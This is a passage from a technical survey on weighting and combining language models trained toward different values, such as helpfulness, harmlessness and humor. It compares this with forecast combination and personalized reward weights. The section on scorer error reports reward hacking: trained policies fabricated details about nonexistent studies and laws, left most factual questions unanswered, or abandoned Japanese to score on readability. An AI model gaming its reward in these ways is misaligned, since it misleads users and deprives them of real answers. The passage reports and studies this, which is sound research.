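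They came closer to the third step with three sets of telecommunications questions. They kept the thresholds from the earlier experiments and used a weight of 0.7 for all four models. The average rate of harmful responses on DirectHarm across the 12 combinations of model and task fell from 23.8% to 9.5%. Accuracy never dropped by more than 0.7 points.

This is good evidence that one roughly chosen weight can work on new tasks. It probably works because performance changes little between 0.6 and 0.9, so only a large shift would make 0.7 a bad choice. The experiment shows that the repaired models kept their new skills, but it reused the earlier safety prompts, so it doesn't show that the models were safe against new kinds of requests. The telecom results also include no equal-weight merge.

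### When the scorer changes

Djuhera and colleagues also had a second safety classifier, ShieldGemma, label the responses that Llama Guard had scored. The two classifiers' percentages never differed by more than 1.3 points, so the choice between them would hardly have affected any weight. This is a mild change of scorer, though, because both are classifiers of similar size that do the same job.

Less similar scorers can disagree completely. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a model to be helpful, one to be unhelpful, one to be harmless and one to be harmful. They subtracted the unhelpful version's parameters from the helpful one's to get a helpfulness vector, and the harmful version's from the harmless one's to get a harmlessness vector. They then added both vectors to the starting model, each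 with a weight of 1.

They tested harmlessness on 900 prompts from three sources, with three kinds of scorer. The next table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B. The preference model and GPT-4o give higher scores to safer responses, while Perspective API, a tool that rates how toxic a text is, gives them lower scores.

| Method | Preference model | GPT-4o | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 5.04 (best) | 7.48 | 0.065 (worst) |
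| Rewarded soup | 4.76 | 8.65 (best) | 0.058 |
| Preference vectors | 3.59 | 7.89 | 0.050 |
| DPO, safety first | −0.17 | 6.37 | 0.047 (best) |
| BFPO | −1.58 (worst) | 5.66 (worst) | 0.053 |

Safe RLHF ranked first on one measure and last on another for the same model, probably partly because Perspective API rates wording, so a polite answer to a dangerous question can score well. Helpfulness results were more stable, with the preference vectors scoring highest on all three starting models according to both the preference model and GPT-4o. Fixed, equal weights can thus carry over between models without tuning.

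When scorers disagree, tuned weights can be worse than equal ones even with unlimited tuning data. Suppose a weight of w on the harmlessness model reduces helpfulness by w² and leaves c(1 − w)² of harm, where c depends on how severely the scorer judges harm. The sum of the lost helpfulness and remaining harm is smallest at w = c/(1 + c). A lenient scorer with c = 0.25 leads to a weight of 0.20, and a strict one with c = 1 leads to 0.50, the equal weight.

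| Weight on harmlessness | Total loss, lenient scorer | Total loss, strict scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, tuned on the lenient scorer | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 0.50, equal | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The tuned weight performs clearly better on the scorer used to choose it but clearly worse on the other. More prompts would only confirm the weight of 0.20.

### Choosing weights for the worst-off value

Some researchers give up looking for the weights that did best on past data. They look for a combination that does tolerably well whichever value later turns out to matter most. Let Jₖ(π) measure how well a policy π does on value k. The max–min objective is

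max over π of [min over w of Σ wₖJₖ(π)],

where the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. A weighted average can't be lower than its smallest part, so the inner minimum is just the lowest Jₖ. If a policy scores at least 50 on every value, it scores at least 50 for anyone, whatever importance that person gives to each value.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, apply this objective to output mixing. They first put the rewards on a common scale by subtracting β log Zₖ from each reward, where Zₖ is the constant that makes the probabilities of the specialist policy πₖ add up to one. The weights then follow in three steps:

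1. As in the derivation of output mixing, the average reward minus the KL penalty equals β log Zₖ − β · KL(π ‖ πₖ). The rescaling removes the first term, so Jₖ(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ πₖ). The policy does well on a value if it stays close to the specialist for that value.
2. For fixed weights, the best policy is the familiar weighted product of the specialists, and its weighted score is β log Z(w). Z(w) is the sum of the products Π πₖ(y)^wₖ over all responses.
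3. The worst-case weights are the ones that make log Z(w), averaged over prompts, as small as possible. A minimax theorem allows the policy and the weights to be chosen in either order.

The method therefore finds the policy whose largest divergence from any specialist is as small as possible. In the earlier example with three responses, the helpfulness policy had probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the harmlessness policy had 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The max–min weight on helpfulness is 0.51, and the mixed policy's divergence from each specialist is then 0.28.

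We can add a humor policy with probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. The mixed policy's divergence from it is only 0.03, so humor is already far from being the worst-off value and gets a weight of zero, rather than the one-third that equal weights would give it.

This rule handles duplicates better than the simple average does. Qian and colleagues found that adding a copy of an existing forecast made the simple average worse. A second copy of the harmlessness policy would raise that policy's total weight from one-half to two-thirds in an equal-weight mixture, but it leaves the max–min policy unchanged. However, a badly trained specialist may be far from all the others, and the rule then gives it a large weight.

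Wang, Gui and colleagues tested the method on versions of Qwen 2.5-7B trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. They started with equal weights and adjusted them repeatedly, each time using one prompt and 40 responses sampled from the reference model. With a weak penalty for departing from the reference model (β = 0.1), the weight on humor fell to about zero. With a stronger penalty (β = 0.5), the three weights stayed closer together. The weights therefore depended on the training penalty, even though the values and the starting model were the same.

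Wang, Gui and colleagues suggest that the harmlessness model was already funny enough to replace the humor model. Scores from their humor reward model support this, but the harmlessness model won only 46.3% of the GPT-judged humor comparisons against the reference model, excluding ties.

The next table gives win rates against the reference model and compares MPO with an equal-weight rewarded soup.

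| Penalty β | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rewarded soup | 44.8% | 59.4% | 56.4% | 44.8% |
| 0.1 | MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% | 54.1% | 46.3% |
| 0.5 | Rewarded soup | 51.9% | 53.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | MPO | 54.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% | 53.1% |

MPO had the higher minimum win rate in both cases, as intended. With the weak penalty, it raised the lowest win rate by 1.5 points but lowered the average of the three win rates from 53.5% to 51.2%. Someone who cares equally about harmlessness and humor would have to put about 74% of the total importance on helpfulness before MPO became the better choice.

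The comparison can't show how much the learned weights contributed, because it also replaces merging with output mixing. Shi and colleagues found that mixing beat merging even when both used equal weights. Adding an equal-weight output mixture of the same three policies would separate the two effects.

The max–min guarantee covers little beyond a change in priorities. It holds for the average over the prompts used to find the weights. If new users ask mostly about medicine, the specialists may diverge in different ways, and another value may be served worst. The guarantee also doesn't cover a new scorer, because each specialist reflects the judgments used to train it.

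### Recomputing the weights during each response

Weights chosen once for all prompts can be wrong for any particular prompt. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, argue against tuning weights on validation data because the best weights may change when the model is in use. They give this as a motivation and don't measure the damage. Their method recomputes the weights several times within every response.

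The method uses a single language model together with a predictor for each value, which estimates the final reward from an unfinished response. In the main experiments, each step works as follows:

1. The model proposes 16 possible continuations, each 16 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).
2. The predictors give each continuation a value Vₖ for every objective.
3. The method finds the weights that minimize log E[exp(c · Σ wₖVₖ)], where E is the average over the continuations.
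4. It keeps the continuation with the highest weighted value and moves on.

A small c keeps the weights nearly equal, and a large c puts most of the weight on the objective with the lowest expected reward. In the exact solution, all objectives with positive weight have the same expected reward, and any with zero weight have higher expected rewards.

Suppose one continuation has predicted values of 0.90 for helpfulness and 0.10 for harmlessness, and another has 0.50 and 0.45. With equal weights, the first scores higher, 0.50 to 0.475. Worst-case weighting puts all the weight on the lower value, which is harmlessness for both, so the second scores higher, 0.45 to 0.10.

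Adding 1 to every harmlessness value would reverse this choice, because helpfulness would then be the lower value for both continuations and the first would win. The choice under equal weights wouldn't change, since both totals would rise by the same amount. Worst-case weights therefore depend on where each scale has its zero, and a scorer with a different zero can change the responses even if it ranks them all in the same order.

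Son and colleagues tested the robust method on 1,024 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. A response won if the lower of its two scores beat the lower score of the reference model's response. With GPT-4o as a new scorer, the robust method won 59.1% of the time and equal weights won 57.6%. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The robust method took less than 4.5% longer to run than fixed weights.

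The benefit was clearer on a test with five objectives, where equal weights improved the other objectives but reduced safety. In tests with up to ten values, the robust method's worst-case reward was always higher than that of equal weights, although both did worse as the number of values grew. These scores came from the same reward models that were behind the predictors, so the scores are weaker evidence than GPT-4o's judgments about what happens when the scorer changes.

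Computing new weights for each prompt avoids failures caused by reusing weights tuned on a different kind of prompt. But the team trained the predictors on responses to earlier prompts, so they may still misjudge which value is worst off when a prompt is unfamiliar.

### Choosing which weights to train on

Instead of combining several models, a developer can train one model to follow whatever weights appear in its prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." The developer still has to choose which weights to use in training, and Lee, Cho and Park (2026) show in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that this choice matters.

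Training weights were drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which can be set to favor nearly equal weights, extreme ones or neither. Of three fixed distributions, the one that favored nearly equal weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humor and helpfulness, so testing only the first pair would have led a developer to the wrong choice for the second.

Their method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution during training. It alternates between improving the model and shifting the distribution toward the weights for which the model currently does worst. The objective is

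max over θ of [min over a of E(Σ wₖJₖ)],

where θ is the model's parameters, a sets the shape of the Dirichlet distribution, and E averages over weights drawn from it. Using a distribution instead of the single worst setting keeps the training from jumping between isolated points. To stop a reward with large numbers from dominating, the method replaces each reward with an approximate rank among the responses in the same batch when it updates the distribution.

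On versions of LLaMA-2-7B, MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs of values. On BeaverTails, a safety dataset, it also had the best worst-case result across the weights. Training on BeaverTails took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 18.53 for a rewarded soup and 101.94 for separate models at 11 settings.

Lee and colleagues also took the responses that each method had already produced for harmlessness and helpfulness and rescored them with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead. A competing method, Rewards-in-Context, did well on the original reward models but very badly on the new ones, which suggests that it had overfit to the original ones. This shows directly that success on one scorer may not carry over to another, although the experiment compared training methods rather than tuned and equal weights.

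In another experiment, a model trained on one pair of values had to balance the other pair, with only the instruction in the prompt changed. Its responses covered a range of trade-offs four to five times as wide as the untrained model's. The model had learned something general about following stated weights. A fixed set of merging weights can't follow stated weights at all, but the trained model still needs someone to state the right ones.

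## Can one user's weights be learned from a few answers?

A developer who tunes weights for everyone can collect thousands of examples, but a person who wants an assistant suited to their own taste may answer only ten or twenty questions before losing patience. Few forecasters have had to estimate weights from so few observations. Each answer also holds less information than a forecast error, because it is a choice between two responses rather than a number. If estimation error does serious harm anywhere in the combination of aligned models, it should do so when the weights are fitted to one user.

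### A user's reward as a weighted sum

The main methods share one model, in which a user's reward for a response y is

r(y) = Σ wₖφₖ(y).

The base rewards φₖ are the same for everyone, and the weights wₖ are specific to the user. A base reward might measure detail or humor, but most methods learn the base rewards from past users' choices, so they have no names. Under the standard preference model, the user prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(Σ wₖdₖ), where dₖ = φₖ(y₁) − φₖ(y₂). Once the base rewards are fixed, logistic regression finds the weights that make the user's choices most probable.

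Suppose there are two base rewards, detail and humor, with weights w and 1 − w. Each question offers a detailed response and a funny one. The detailed response scores 2 points higher on detail and 2 points lower on humor, so the user picks it with probability σ(4w − 2). The user picks the detailed response on three of four such questions.

| Weight on detail | Chance of picking the detailed response | Probability of these four answers |
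|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 31% | 0.021 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.063 |
| 0.77 (best fit) | 75% | 0.105 |
| 1.00 | 88% | 0.081 |

The best-fitting weight is 0.77, but a standard 95% range runs from 0.26 to 1. Consistent answers can mislead even more. One in eight users who weight the two qualities equally would favor the same quality in all four answers, and the regression would then give that quality all the weight. If the weights didn't have to sum to one, they would grow without limit, because larger weights always make consistent answers more probable.

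By the earlier formula, estimating k weights from n examples adds about k/(2n) to the log loss, which gives a rough break-even point. For a user whose true weight on detail is 0.60, estimating the weight beats leaving it at 0.50 only after about 26 answers. With five free weights and the same possible gain, the break-even point rises to about 128 answers. A user with a true weight of 0.77 has much more to gain and breaks even after about four answers, though the approximation is crude for so few.

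Estimating weights is still far safer than training a separate reward model for each user. In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to identify 20 features of the responses in a questionnaire, such as caution or humor. A small language model scored every response on each feature, and they fitted only the 20 weights to each user. The next table compares this with training all the parameters of a reward model on the same answers. The users were ten fantasy characters and eight simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o.

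| Users | Answers per user | Method | Accuracy on tuning data | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy characters | 64 | 20 weights | 75.3% | 69.4% |
| Fantasy characters | 64 | Full reward model | 96.0% | 63.9% |
| Simulated readers | 50 | 20 weights | 80.6% | 75.3% |
| Simulated readers | 50 | Full reward model | 99.6% | 72.0% |

The generalization gap was about 5 or 6 points for the weights and about 30 for the full model. This matches the results for merging, where tuning a few weights beat further training when data were scarce. Each answer also gave more information than a yes or no, because the user picked one of three or four responses.

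### The average user as the baseline

Equal weights have no clear meaning when the base rewards are learned. Replacing the base rewards with mixtures of one another and adjusting every user's weights to compensate leaves every prediction the same, but it can make equal weights unequal. The natural counterpart of the simple average is therefore an average-user model, a single reward model trained on everyone's choices and applied to each user unchanged.

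How much personal weights can gain depends on how much users disagree. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. The best single choice pleases 51% of them, while a system that knew each user's preference could please everyone. If 90% agreed, knowing the user could add at most 10 percentage points. Barreto and colleagues also prove that when all users agree, a model that distinguishes between them cannot achieve lower error and generally needs more data. In their experiments with language models, the advantage of adapting to the user grew with the number of raters and with how much they disagreed.

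*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared personal weights with an average-user model. The method learns the base rewards and past users' weights together, then freezes the base rewards and fits only the weights for each new user. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one. Bose and colleagues chose the number of base rewards, from 2 to 50, by cross-validation.

The first test used simulated users with nine answers each. The method predicted 93.3% of new users' choices when the users differed greatly, compared with 86.4% for the average-user model. When the users were more alike, the figures were 96.1% and 93.1%. These conditions were easy because each user's taste was an exact weighted sum of ten known reward models, and every question paired the user's favorite response with their least favorite.

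Bose and colleagues also used choices by real people. In the Reddit data, 40 paid workers compared summaries of posts, and each new user supplied 50 answers. In PRISM, a collection of conversations with people from 75 countries, each new user supplied fewer than four on average. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) reran LoRe on both datasets alongside their own method, meta reward modeling. The table gives accuracy for new users.

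| Data | Experiment by | Average-user model | LoRe | Meta reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% | – |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Reddit, 100 answers per past user | Bose and colleagues | 60.0% | 66.2% | – |
| Reddit, 100 answers per past user | Cai and colleagues | 67.8% | 68.6% | 69.0% |
| Reddit, 150 answers per past user | Bose and colleagues | 64.3% | 66.7% | – |
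| Reddit, 150 answers per past user | Cai and colleagues | 68.2% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The two sets of results disagree most on PRISM. The first shows a ten-point gain from fewer than four answers, which would be remarkable, but the rerun shows a loss of about one point. In both experiments, LoRe was about as accurate for new users as for past ones, so the disagreement isn't specific to new users.

On Reddit, LoRe scored higher in the rerun than in its original test, but its advantage shrank because the average-user model improved by more, from 60.0% to 67.8% in the first setting. Much of LoRe's original gain there may therefore reflect a weak baseline. Forecasting studies that compare a new method with a poorly chosen benchmark may overstate its gain in the same way.

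A 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues, cited in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026), also found that models without personalization often matched or beat personalized ones, both at predicting choices and at producing good responses.

### Asking better questions

A developer can choose what to ask next, whereas forecasters have to wait for each new outcome. The four questions in the worked example were all of one kind, so if the weights can have any sum, the answers determine only the difference between them, which is about 0.55. Weights of 0.55 and 0 fit the answers exactly as well as 3.05 and 2.50. The developer can tell these apart by offering a response that is both more detailed and funnier than its rival. A user with the first pair of weights would pick it 75% of the time, and a user with the second pair would pick it almost always.

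Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, automate this choice. For a possible question with reward differences d, they measure the uncertainty of the prediction as

√(d′H⁻¹d), where H = Σ p(1 − p)dd′ + cI.

The sum runs over the questions already asked, p is the predicted probability that the user prefers the first response to each, and I is the identity matrix. The number c comes from a penalty on the squared weights, which pulls them toward zero, the value that represents no preference. H is large in directions that earlier questions have covered, so the rule favors questions that cover new ones. In one test, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

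Shenfeld and colleagues used eight base rewards for a set of simulated users and six for a version of PRISM with simulated judgments. With 40 answers per user, using more than six base rewards added little benefit. For the first set of users, responses chosen with personal weights beat the starting model's responses 77% of the time after 5 answers, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20, as judged by a language model.

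Their method also clearly beat an average-user model, but the simulated users made that baseline unusually weak. Each of the 84 users had two traits drawn from seven opposed pairs, such as verbose or concise, and the set included every possible combination. Each trait was therefore as common as its opposite, so the average user had no preference on any of the seven pairs. Real users' preferences are unlikely to balance so exactly.

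Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, who answered 15 questions to set their weights and then judged 15 pairs of responses. They preferred the personalized response to GPT-4o's default 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the personal weights. The system produced many revisions of the default response and picked the one that best fitted the user. The volunteers were also all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science or engineering at Harvard and MIT, so they may have shared many preferences. Picking from the same revisions with one set of average weights would show how much the personal weights added.

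### Starting from what other users have in common

Meta reward modeling gives every new user the same starting weights, w₀, and then adjusts them with one step of gradient descent on the user's answers. Cai and colleagues train w₀ and the base rewards so that the adjusted weights predict a user's other choices well. They also give more influence to users whose choices are hard to predict.

Stopping after one step is a form of shrinkage. Suppose there is one weight, the loss is quadratic with second derivative h, and the step size is α. If ŵ is the weight that best fits the user's answers, one step leads to

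w = w₀ + αh(ŵ − w₀) = (1 − λ)ŵ + λw₀, with λ = 1 − αh.

This is the forecasters' shrinkage formula with w₀ in place of equal weights. If the loss is summed over the answers, h grows with their number, so a user's weights move further from the common start as the user answers more questions.

On PRISM, when each user's weights were fitted independently, accuracy for new users was 63.1%, about one point below the 64.2% of the average-user model, which ignores the user's answers. This is the counterpart of harmful overfitting in forecast combination. The common start, a form of shrinkage, raised accuracy to 64.9%, slightly above the average-user model.

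It is less clear how much of that gain is personal. Cai and colleagues took the step with Adam, a version of gradient descent whose first step changes each weight by about the chosen step size, however large the gradient. For PRISM the step size was 0.001, so one step leaves the weights almost where they started unless the base rewards have a very large scale. With a single base reward, a positive weight can't change which response scores higher, so that version ranks responses the same way for nearly everyone. Adding a second base reward helped only slightly, and adding more didn't help. Accuracy did rise as new users gave more answers, which suggests that the answers contribute something. Testing w₀ without the step would show how much they contribute.

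The results for the worst-served users are also hard to interpret. Among new users, the tenth with the lowest accuracy averaged 37.9% under meta reward modeling and 36.1% without the common start, both below the 50% expected from guessing. But on a short test, the lowest scores are partly due to bad luck. If the model were 65% accurate for every user and each user had ten test questions, the bottom tenth would still average about 37%.

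### Which past users a newcomer needs

All these methods depend on the base rewards, and a newcomer's answers can't correct errors in them. Suppose every past user gave detail and humor equal weight. Their choices would depend only on the sum of the detail reward φ₁ and the humor reward φ₂. A method could add any error g to the detail reward, subtract it from the humor reward, and predict every past choice just as well. A newcomer who cared only about humor would then get the wrong humor reward. More answers wouldn't correct it, because they only change how the two faulty rewards are weighted.

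One past user with weights of 2 and 1 would expose the error, since that user's predicted reward would be off by 2g − g = g. Kang generalizes this by requiring the average of (w′g)² over past users to be above zero for every error g in the base rewards that could change someone's best response. This condition holds if the past users' weights vary in as many independent directions as there are base rewards. A thousand people with the same tastes provide one direction, and LoRe's 20 past Reddit users could provide at most 20.

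When the condition holds, Kang proves that a simple learner's total regret, the reward lost by recommending the wrong responses, stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. When the condition fails, the regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The proofs assume that every user's best response beats the next best by a fixed margin. They also cover a fixed group of users who keep giving feedback, so they don't establish how many answers a newcomer needs. Kang's result for a fixed dataset reaches its fast rate without assuming diversity, which suggests that the rate there depends largely on the other assumptions.

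Barreto and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about collecting data. With m raters who each give n answers, the noise in the training loss has a variance of

(within/n + between)/m,

where "within" is how much the loss varies among one rater's answers and "between" is how much its average varies among raters. Suppose these are 4 and 1. A thousand answers from 10 raters give a variance of 0.104, while one answer from each of 1,000 raters gives 0.005. More answers per rater reduce only the first term. The base rewards therefore benefit most from many people answering a little, even though each newcomer's own weights improve only with that person's answers.

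### From predicting choices to writing responses

If each base reward has its own policy, the fitted reward weights can also be used to mix the policies' outputs. Bose and colleagues show that a developer can also skip the reward models and fit the weights directly to the policies' log-probabilities. Either way, the weights now control what the model writes, so errors in them have a different effect.

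Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 rank responses the same way as 0.75 and 0.25, and the larger pair only means that the user chose more consistently. But in a mixture of policies, the larger pair, which sums to 2, gives the reference policy a weight of −1 and moves the model twice as far from it. A developer who doesn't want more consistent users to get more extreme models has to rescale the weights to sum to one.

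Small errors in the weights can also change behavior abruptly. In the example of detail and humor, suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write either response and the KL penalty β is 0.1. The mixed policy then writes the detailed response 12% of the time if the weight on detail is 0.45, and 88% of the time if it is 0.55. Even 40 answers would leave a standard error of about 0.08 in the estimated weight. The user loses little, because anyone with a weight so near 0.50 has almost no preference between the two responses. But if the two rewards were helpfulness and harmlessness, the change in behavior could affect other people, whose preferences the user's answers don't measure.

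If the developer merges the models instead, even the right reward weights may not be the best merging weights. Better predictions don't always produce better responses either. Thonet and colleagues used the 20 fitted weights and the full reward model to train policies in the same way, then had a language model compare the policies' responses with the untuned model's. For the fantasy characters, the policies trained with the weights won 80.5% of comparisons and those trained with the full reward model won 74.0%. For the simulated readers, the win rates were 73.8% and 74.4%, although the weights had predicted these readers' choices about four points more accurately. The policies trained with the weights still scored higher on a separate rating of how well each response suited the reader.

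## Where does the comparison with forecasting fail?

Forecasters combine predictions of the same quantity, in the same units, and later see the outcome. Models trained toward different values don't predict a common quantity, and no later outcome shows the right balance between those values. The forecasting results about equal weights therefore don't all carry over, though estimation error still matters whenever a developer fits weights to a sample of prompts.

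### The scorer can be wrong

A published growth figure shows how far each forecast missed. A response that trades helpfulness against harmlessness gets its score from a reward model or a language model acting as judge, and that score may be wrong. Suppose the best weight on one of two models is w*, but the scorer would favor w* + b even with unlimited tuning data. If tuning on n examples adds noise with variance s²/n, the average squared distance from w* is

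b² + s²/n.

More prompts reduce only the second term, so learned weights can stay worse than equal weights no matter how much tuning data there is, as in the earlier example with a lenient and a strict scorer.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that adding the same constant to every score does no harm, because the ranking of responses stays the same. The damage from an error therefore depends on which behaviors it favors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the error favors a rare, bad answer. A model can give three answers, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a misleading feature. Only the third answer has that feature, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The table shows what happens as training weakens the penalty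 β for departing from the original model.

| Penalty β | Average reward | Average true quality | Chance of the third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 86% |

At first the policy mostly drops the second answer, which improves quality. Then the third answer becomes dominant, and quality falls while the reward keeps rising.

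*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in policies with one to two billion parameters. The team trained each policy against one reward model and used two larger reward models as the standard of true quality. After 600 training steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in quality. In one run, this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Quality leveled off rather than collapsing, which the team attributes to the KL penalty.

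The policies' faults depended on the reward model. Policies trained against one reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in their answers to at least 97% of test questions. Policies trained against the other left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the starting model.

Quality did fall in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap language model to check each response against a list of criteria. On a separate medical benchmark, a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On a science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step reduced the decline but did not prevent it. Updating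 the scorer does not always prevent over-optimization either. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), policies over-optimized a single-score reward model within 200 steps, even after each update.

These experiments adjusted the policy itself, whereas tuning combination weights only chooses among blends of finished models. A search over two or three weights is far less able to exploit a scorer's mistakes, so the danger is probably smaller than in those experiments. However, the specialists were already trained this way. If the developer tunes the weights with the same reward models, a specialist that learned to exploit its reward model will look better than it is and may get too much weight. This problem is less likely in forecasting because, although official statistics also contain errors, forecasters rarely train their models to exploit them.

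More data can still help if it is used to train the reward model that scores responses. When Wang, Du and colleagues picked the best of 64 responses by reward, 42% of the gain in reward came without a matching gain in quality for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons. That share fell to 25% with 20,000 comparisons and 17% with 80,000.

### Equal weights can favor one value

A simple average of growth forecasts treats the forecasters alike because they all predict the same quantity in the same unit, but rewards for different values have no common unit. This problem is easy to miss in the product rule for output mixing because the rule assumes that every policy had the same training penalty. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*.

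If policy i had its own penalty βᵢ, it is proportional to π_ref · exp(rᵢ/βᵢ). With weights that sum to one, the product becomes

Π πᵢ^wᵢ ∝ π_ref · exp(Σ (wᵢ/βᵢ) rᵢ).

Reward i therefore has an effective weight of wᵢ/βᵢ. If the helpfulness policy has a β of 0.1 and the harmlessness policy has a β of 0.2, equal weights of 0.5 become effective weights of 5 and 2.5, so helpfulness counts twice as much as harmlessness.

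Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to answer or refuse. Answering scores 0.4 higher on helpfulness, and refusing scores 0.4 higher on harmlessness. If the two values count equally, these differences cancel and the combined policy should answer half the time. With nominally equal weights, the log-odds of answering are 5 × 0.4 − 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, so it answers 73% of the time. It would answer half the time with weights of 1/3 on helpfulness and 2/3 on harmlessness.

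A developer who wants stated weights vᵢ and an overall penalty β can set wᵢ = vᵢβᵢ/β. With equal stated weights and an overall penalty of 0.2, helpfulness gets 0.25 and harmlessness gets 0.50. The remaining 0.25 goes to the reference policy, following the formula that *DeRaDiff* (2026) derives for image-generating models.

Rescaling a reward has the same effect as changing its penalty, so doubling rᵢ is the same as halving βᵢ. The scale of a reward model partly reflects how consistent its judges were. If judges pick the better response 88% of the time instead of 73%, the standard preference model scores the two responses two points apart instead of one. A value that people agree on more readily can therefore gain influence without anyone deciding that it matters more.

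Similar distortions occur when developers weight several rewards while training a single model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average total reward. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that when the rewards are uncorrelated, a reward's correlation with the training signal equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. Two rewards with equal nominal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5 therefore have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98. *ParetoSlider* (2026) derives the same kind of distortion for image generators.

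Ichihara's team saw the consequence when they trained a Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with equal weights on accuracy and readability. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability. Standardizing each reward before adding them raised the model's win rate against its untrained version from 35.6% to 68.8%, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

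Even after rewards are standardized, changing their weights may have little effect. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for solving math problems and for keeping its responses short. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on a hard math test by at most 1.3 percentage points, whether or not the rewards were standardized separately. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit. The model kept its responses short at the higher weights because the length reward was much easier to earn. Changing the weight had a more consistent effect once the team gave the length reward only for correct answers.

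How a developer groups the goals also affects their weights. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward made of several groups of terms whose weights sum to one. Splitting one goal into two groups lowered the weight of every other group, and giving one term its own group cut that term's effective weight to a quarter.

Developers can't defend equal weights as assuming nothing about the values, because what "equal" means depends on a convention they choose, such as a common β and standardized rewards. The best defense of the analogy is that they can still apply the forecasting results to the remaining weights once they have chosen a convention.

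### A stated weight is a decision

Forecasters weight models only to improve accuracy, whereas a stated weight expresses someone's judgment about what matters. Shrinking a stated weight toward equality would therefore override that judgment.

A stated weight can still produce different behavior on different prompts. Suppose an output mixture gives equal weight to two policies, each of which either answers or refuses.

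| Prompts | Helpfulness policy answers | Harmlessness policy answers | Mixture answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 90% | 93% |
| Dangerous | 90% | 2% | 30% |

If 1% of the test prompts are dangerous, the mixture gives a harmful answer to 0.3% of all prompts. If 20% of users' prompts are dangerous after launch, that rate rises twentyfold to 6%, although the weight is the same and nobody estimated anything.

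Overfitting becomes possible again when a developer turns stated weights into merging weights. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) found that copying the stated weights missed up to 24.7% of the attainable benefit on a summarization task. They also argue that the best merging weights differ between safe and risky prompts. Their method evolves a small network that sets each layer's weights based on the text. It scores every generation of candidates on a fresh batch of prompts, so a candidate that scores well once by luck is unlikely to survive for long. Their guarantee covers new prompts of the same kind, but they make no claim about different kinds of prompts or deliberate attacks.

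Inferring the stated weights from a user's choices adds another difficulty. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses inferred preferences as merging weights, and its claim that the result is optimal depends on an explicit assumption that the two correspond. It also points out that if the model of the user's preferences is wrong, the inferred weights converge to values that depend on which comparisons the user saw. Asking more questions from the same pool would not correct this.

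### Averaged parameters are not averaged forecasts

For any outcome, the squared error of a weighted average of forecasts can't exceed the weighted average of their squared errors, as long as the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. A bad member can do only limited damage. Output mixing has a similar guarantee for log loss:

−log π_w(y) = −Σ wᵢ log πᵢ(y) + log Z.

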